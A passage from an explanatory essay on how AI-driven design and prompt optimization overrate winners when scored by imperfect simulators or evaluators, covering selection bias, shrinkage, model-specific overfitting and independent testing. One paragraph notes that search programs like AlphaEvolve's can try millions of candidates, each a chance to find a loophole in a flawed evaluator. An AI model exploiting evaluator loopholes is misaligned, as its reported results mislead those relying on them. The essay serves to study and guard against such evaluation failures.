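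A separate check did help. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection, which reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The check took a tenth as many evaluations as the loop.

An AI can also produce designs that work only on the system it tuned them for. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) used several optimizers to improve instructions for the model Gemma 3 12B, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro writing the instructions. On a test of detecting toxic comments, the best of 36 instructions raised accuracy for the worst-served group by 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 points expected from chance. Across three tests, four instructions significantly improved results for the initially worst-served group. None of the four improvements held on two other language models, and two instructions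 made results significantly worse.

If the instructions had been selected only because they scored well by chance, their apparent gain would shrink toward zero but would not usually become a significant loss. Marchenko and Somov therefore conclude that the instructions were fitted to Gemma. Such fitting doesn't matter to someone who will only use Gemma, but it is a serious problem for a simulated design, because the real wing or robot is always a different system from the simulated one.

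### How a stronger designer can reduce the problem

A designer that proposes better candidates can also score fewer of them. If the average wing is 3 points better and the AI scores only ten, the winner scores 32.4 and its true performance is 30.2. The winner of the original search of 1,000 wings scored 1.8 points higher, but its true performance was 29.6.

The image-program experiment may be an example. Shrestha and colleagues also ran a brute-force search that scored 6,000 random combinations of standard image operations for each dataset. On CIFAR-10, with the main type of classifier, the programs they retrained from this search had the highest average score of the five search methods but the lowest average accuracy after 20 passes. The best brute-force program reached 81.2%, compared with 87.3% for the best of OlympicCoder's ten original programs.

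Shrestha and colleagues conclude that taking the best of a few candidates is better than taking the best of thousands, because a large search selects the candidates that the score overrates most. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the score may have carried no information about the outcome, in which case the language models won by proposing better programs. The top scorers of the 6,000 would then be about as good as a random sample of them, whereas they would be worse if the selection did harm. The researchers could have tested this by giving a random sample of the brute-force programs the full 20 passes, but they acknowledge that they did not. The fine-tuned models also learned from the brute-force results, so their 270 candidates did not fully replace the 6,000.

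Counts of AI proposals can also be misleading because they may understate how many candidates were tried. Georgiev and colleagues note that AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples from a language model, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions. But in the mode they mostly used, each sample is a search program that can try millions of candidates. If the evaluator is flawed, each candidate is another chance to find a loophole.

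An AI may also be able to estimate its own error. Hu and Tang calculated the shrinkage factor from a loop's records, using how much the answers to individual questions varied. At 16 questions, the winners' measured leads over the other candidates were 5 points too high on average, and shrinkage brought them to within 0.6 points of the true leads. This worked because the main error was random and visible in the records. If a flow simulation omits bending, the resulting error isn't visible in its scores, so an AI would need real tests or a different simulator to discover it.

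Improving the simulator is more valuable, because it improves both the choice and the forecast. In the wing example, halving the error improves the winning design more than scoring 20 times as many candidates does. Some AI designs have also already worked outside their evaluators. Google DeepMind (2026) reports practical uses of AlphaEvolve, including a circuit in the company's own chips and quantum circuits with ten times less error. This is a company's account of its own successes, so we can't use it to estimate how often high-scoring designs failed.

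### When people cannot judge the design themselves

An experienced engineer may reject a strange wing despite its high score. As AI designs become harder to understand, people will depend more on the score, which may also become less informative. Suppose the AI's wings are all good and differ by only half a point (σ=0.5), while the simulator is no more accurate than before. λ falls from 0.5 to 0.06, so a one-point lead in the simulator predicts a real lead of only 0.06 points. To bring λ back to 0.5, the team would have to cut the simulator's error to a quarter of its current size.

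Real tests can make up for a weak simulator only if testing keeps pace with the supply of new designs. The mathematician Terence Tao argues that verification is becoming the bottleneck in mathematics (The Decoder, *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*). If the same happens in engineering, teams will have to choose what to test from a longer list of designs, so they will depend more on the simulator's ranking.

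Asking several AI systems to judge the design costs less than testing it, but it may add more confidence than accuracy, because the judges may share errors just as related simulators do. *Decision System Engineering* calculates that if the lasting biases of twelve judges have a correlation of 0.9, the panel has only 29% of a single judge's random noise but is almost as biased.

A customer who can't evaluate a wing can still pay for independent wind tunnel tests of the winner and of a few wings chosen at random from the AI's proposals. The test of the winner measures the performance of the wing the customer is buying, and the tests of the random wings show whether the simulator is still as accurate as the team believes. If the AI then uses those results to improve its designs, the customer will need fresh tests for the next version.
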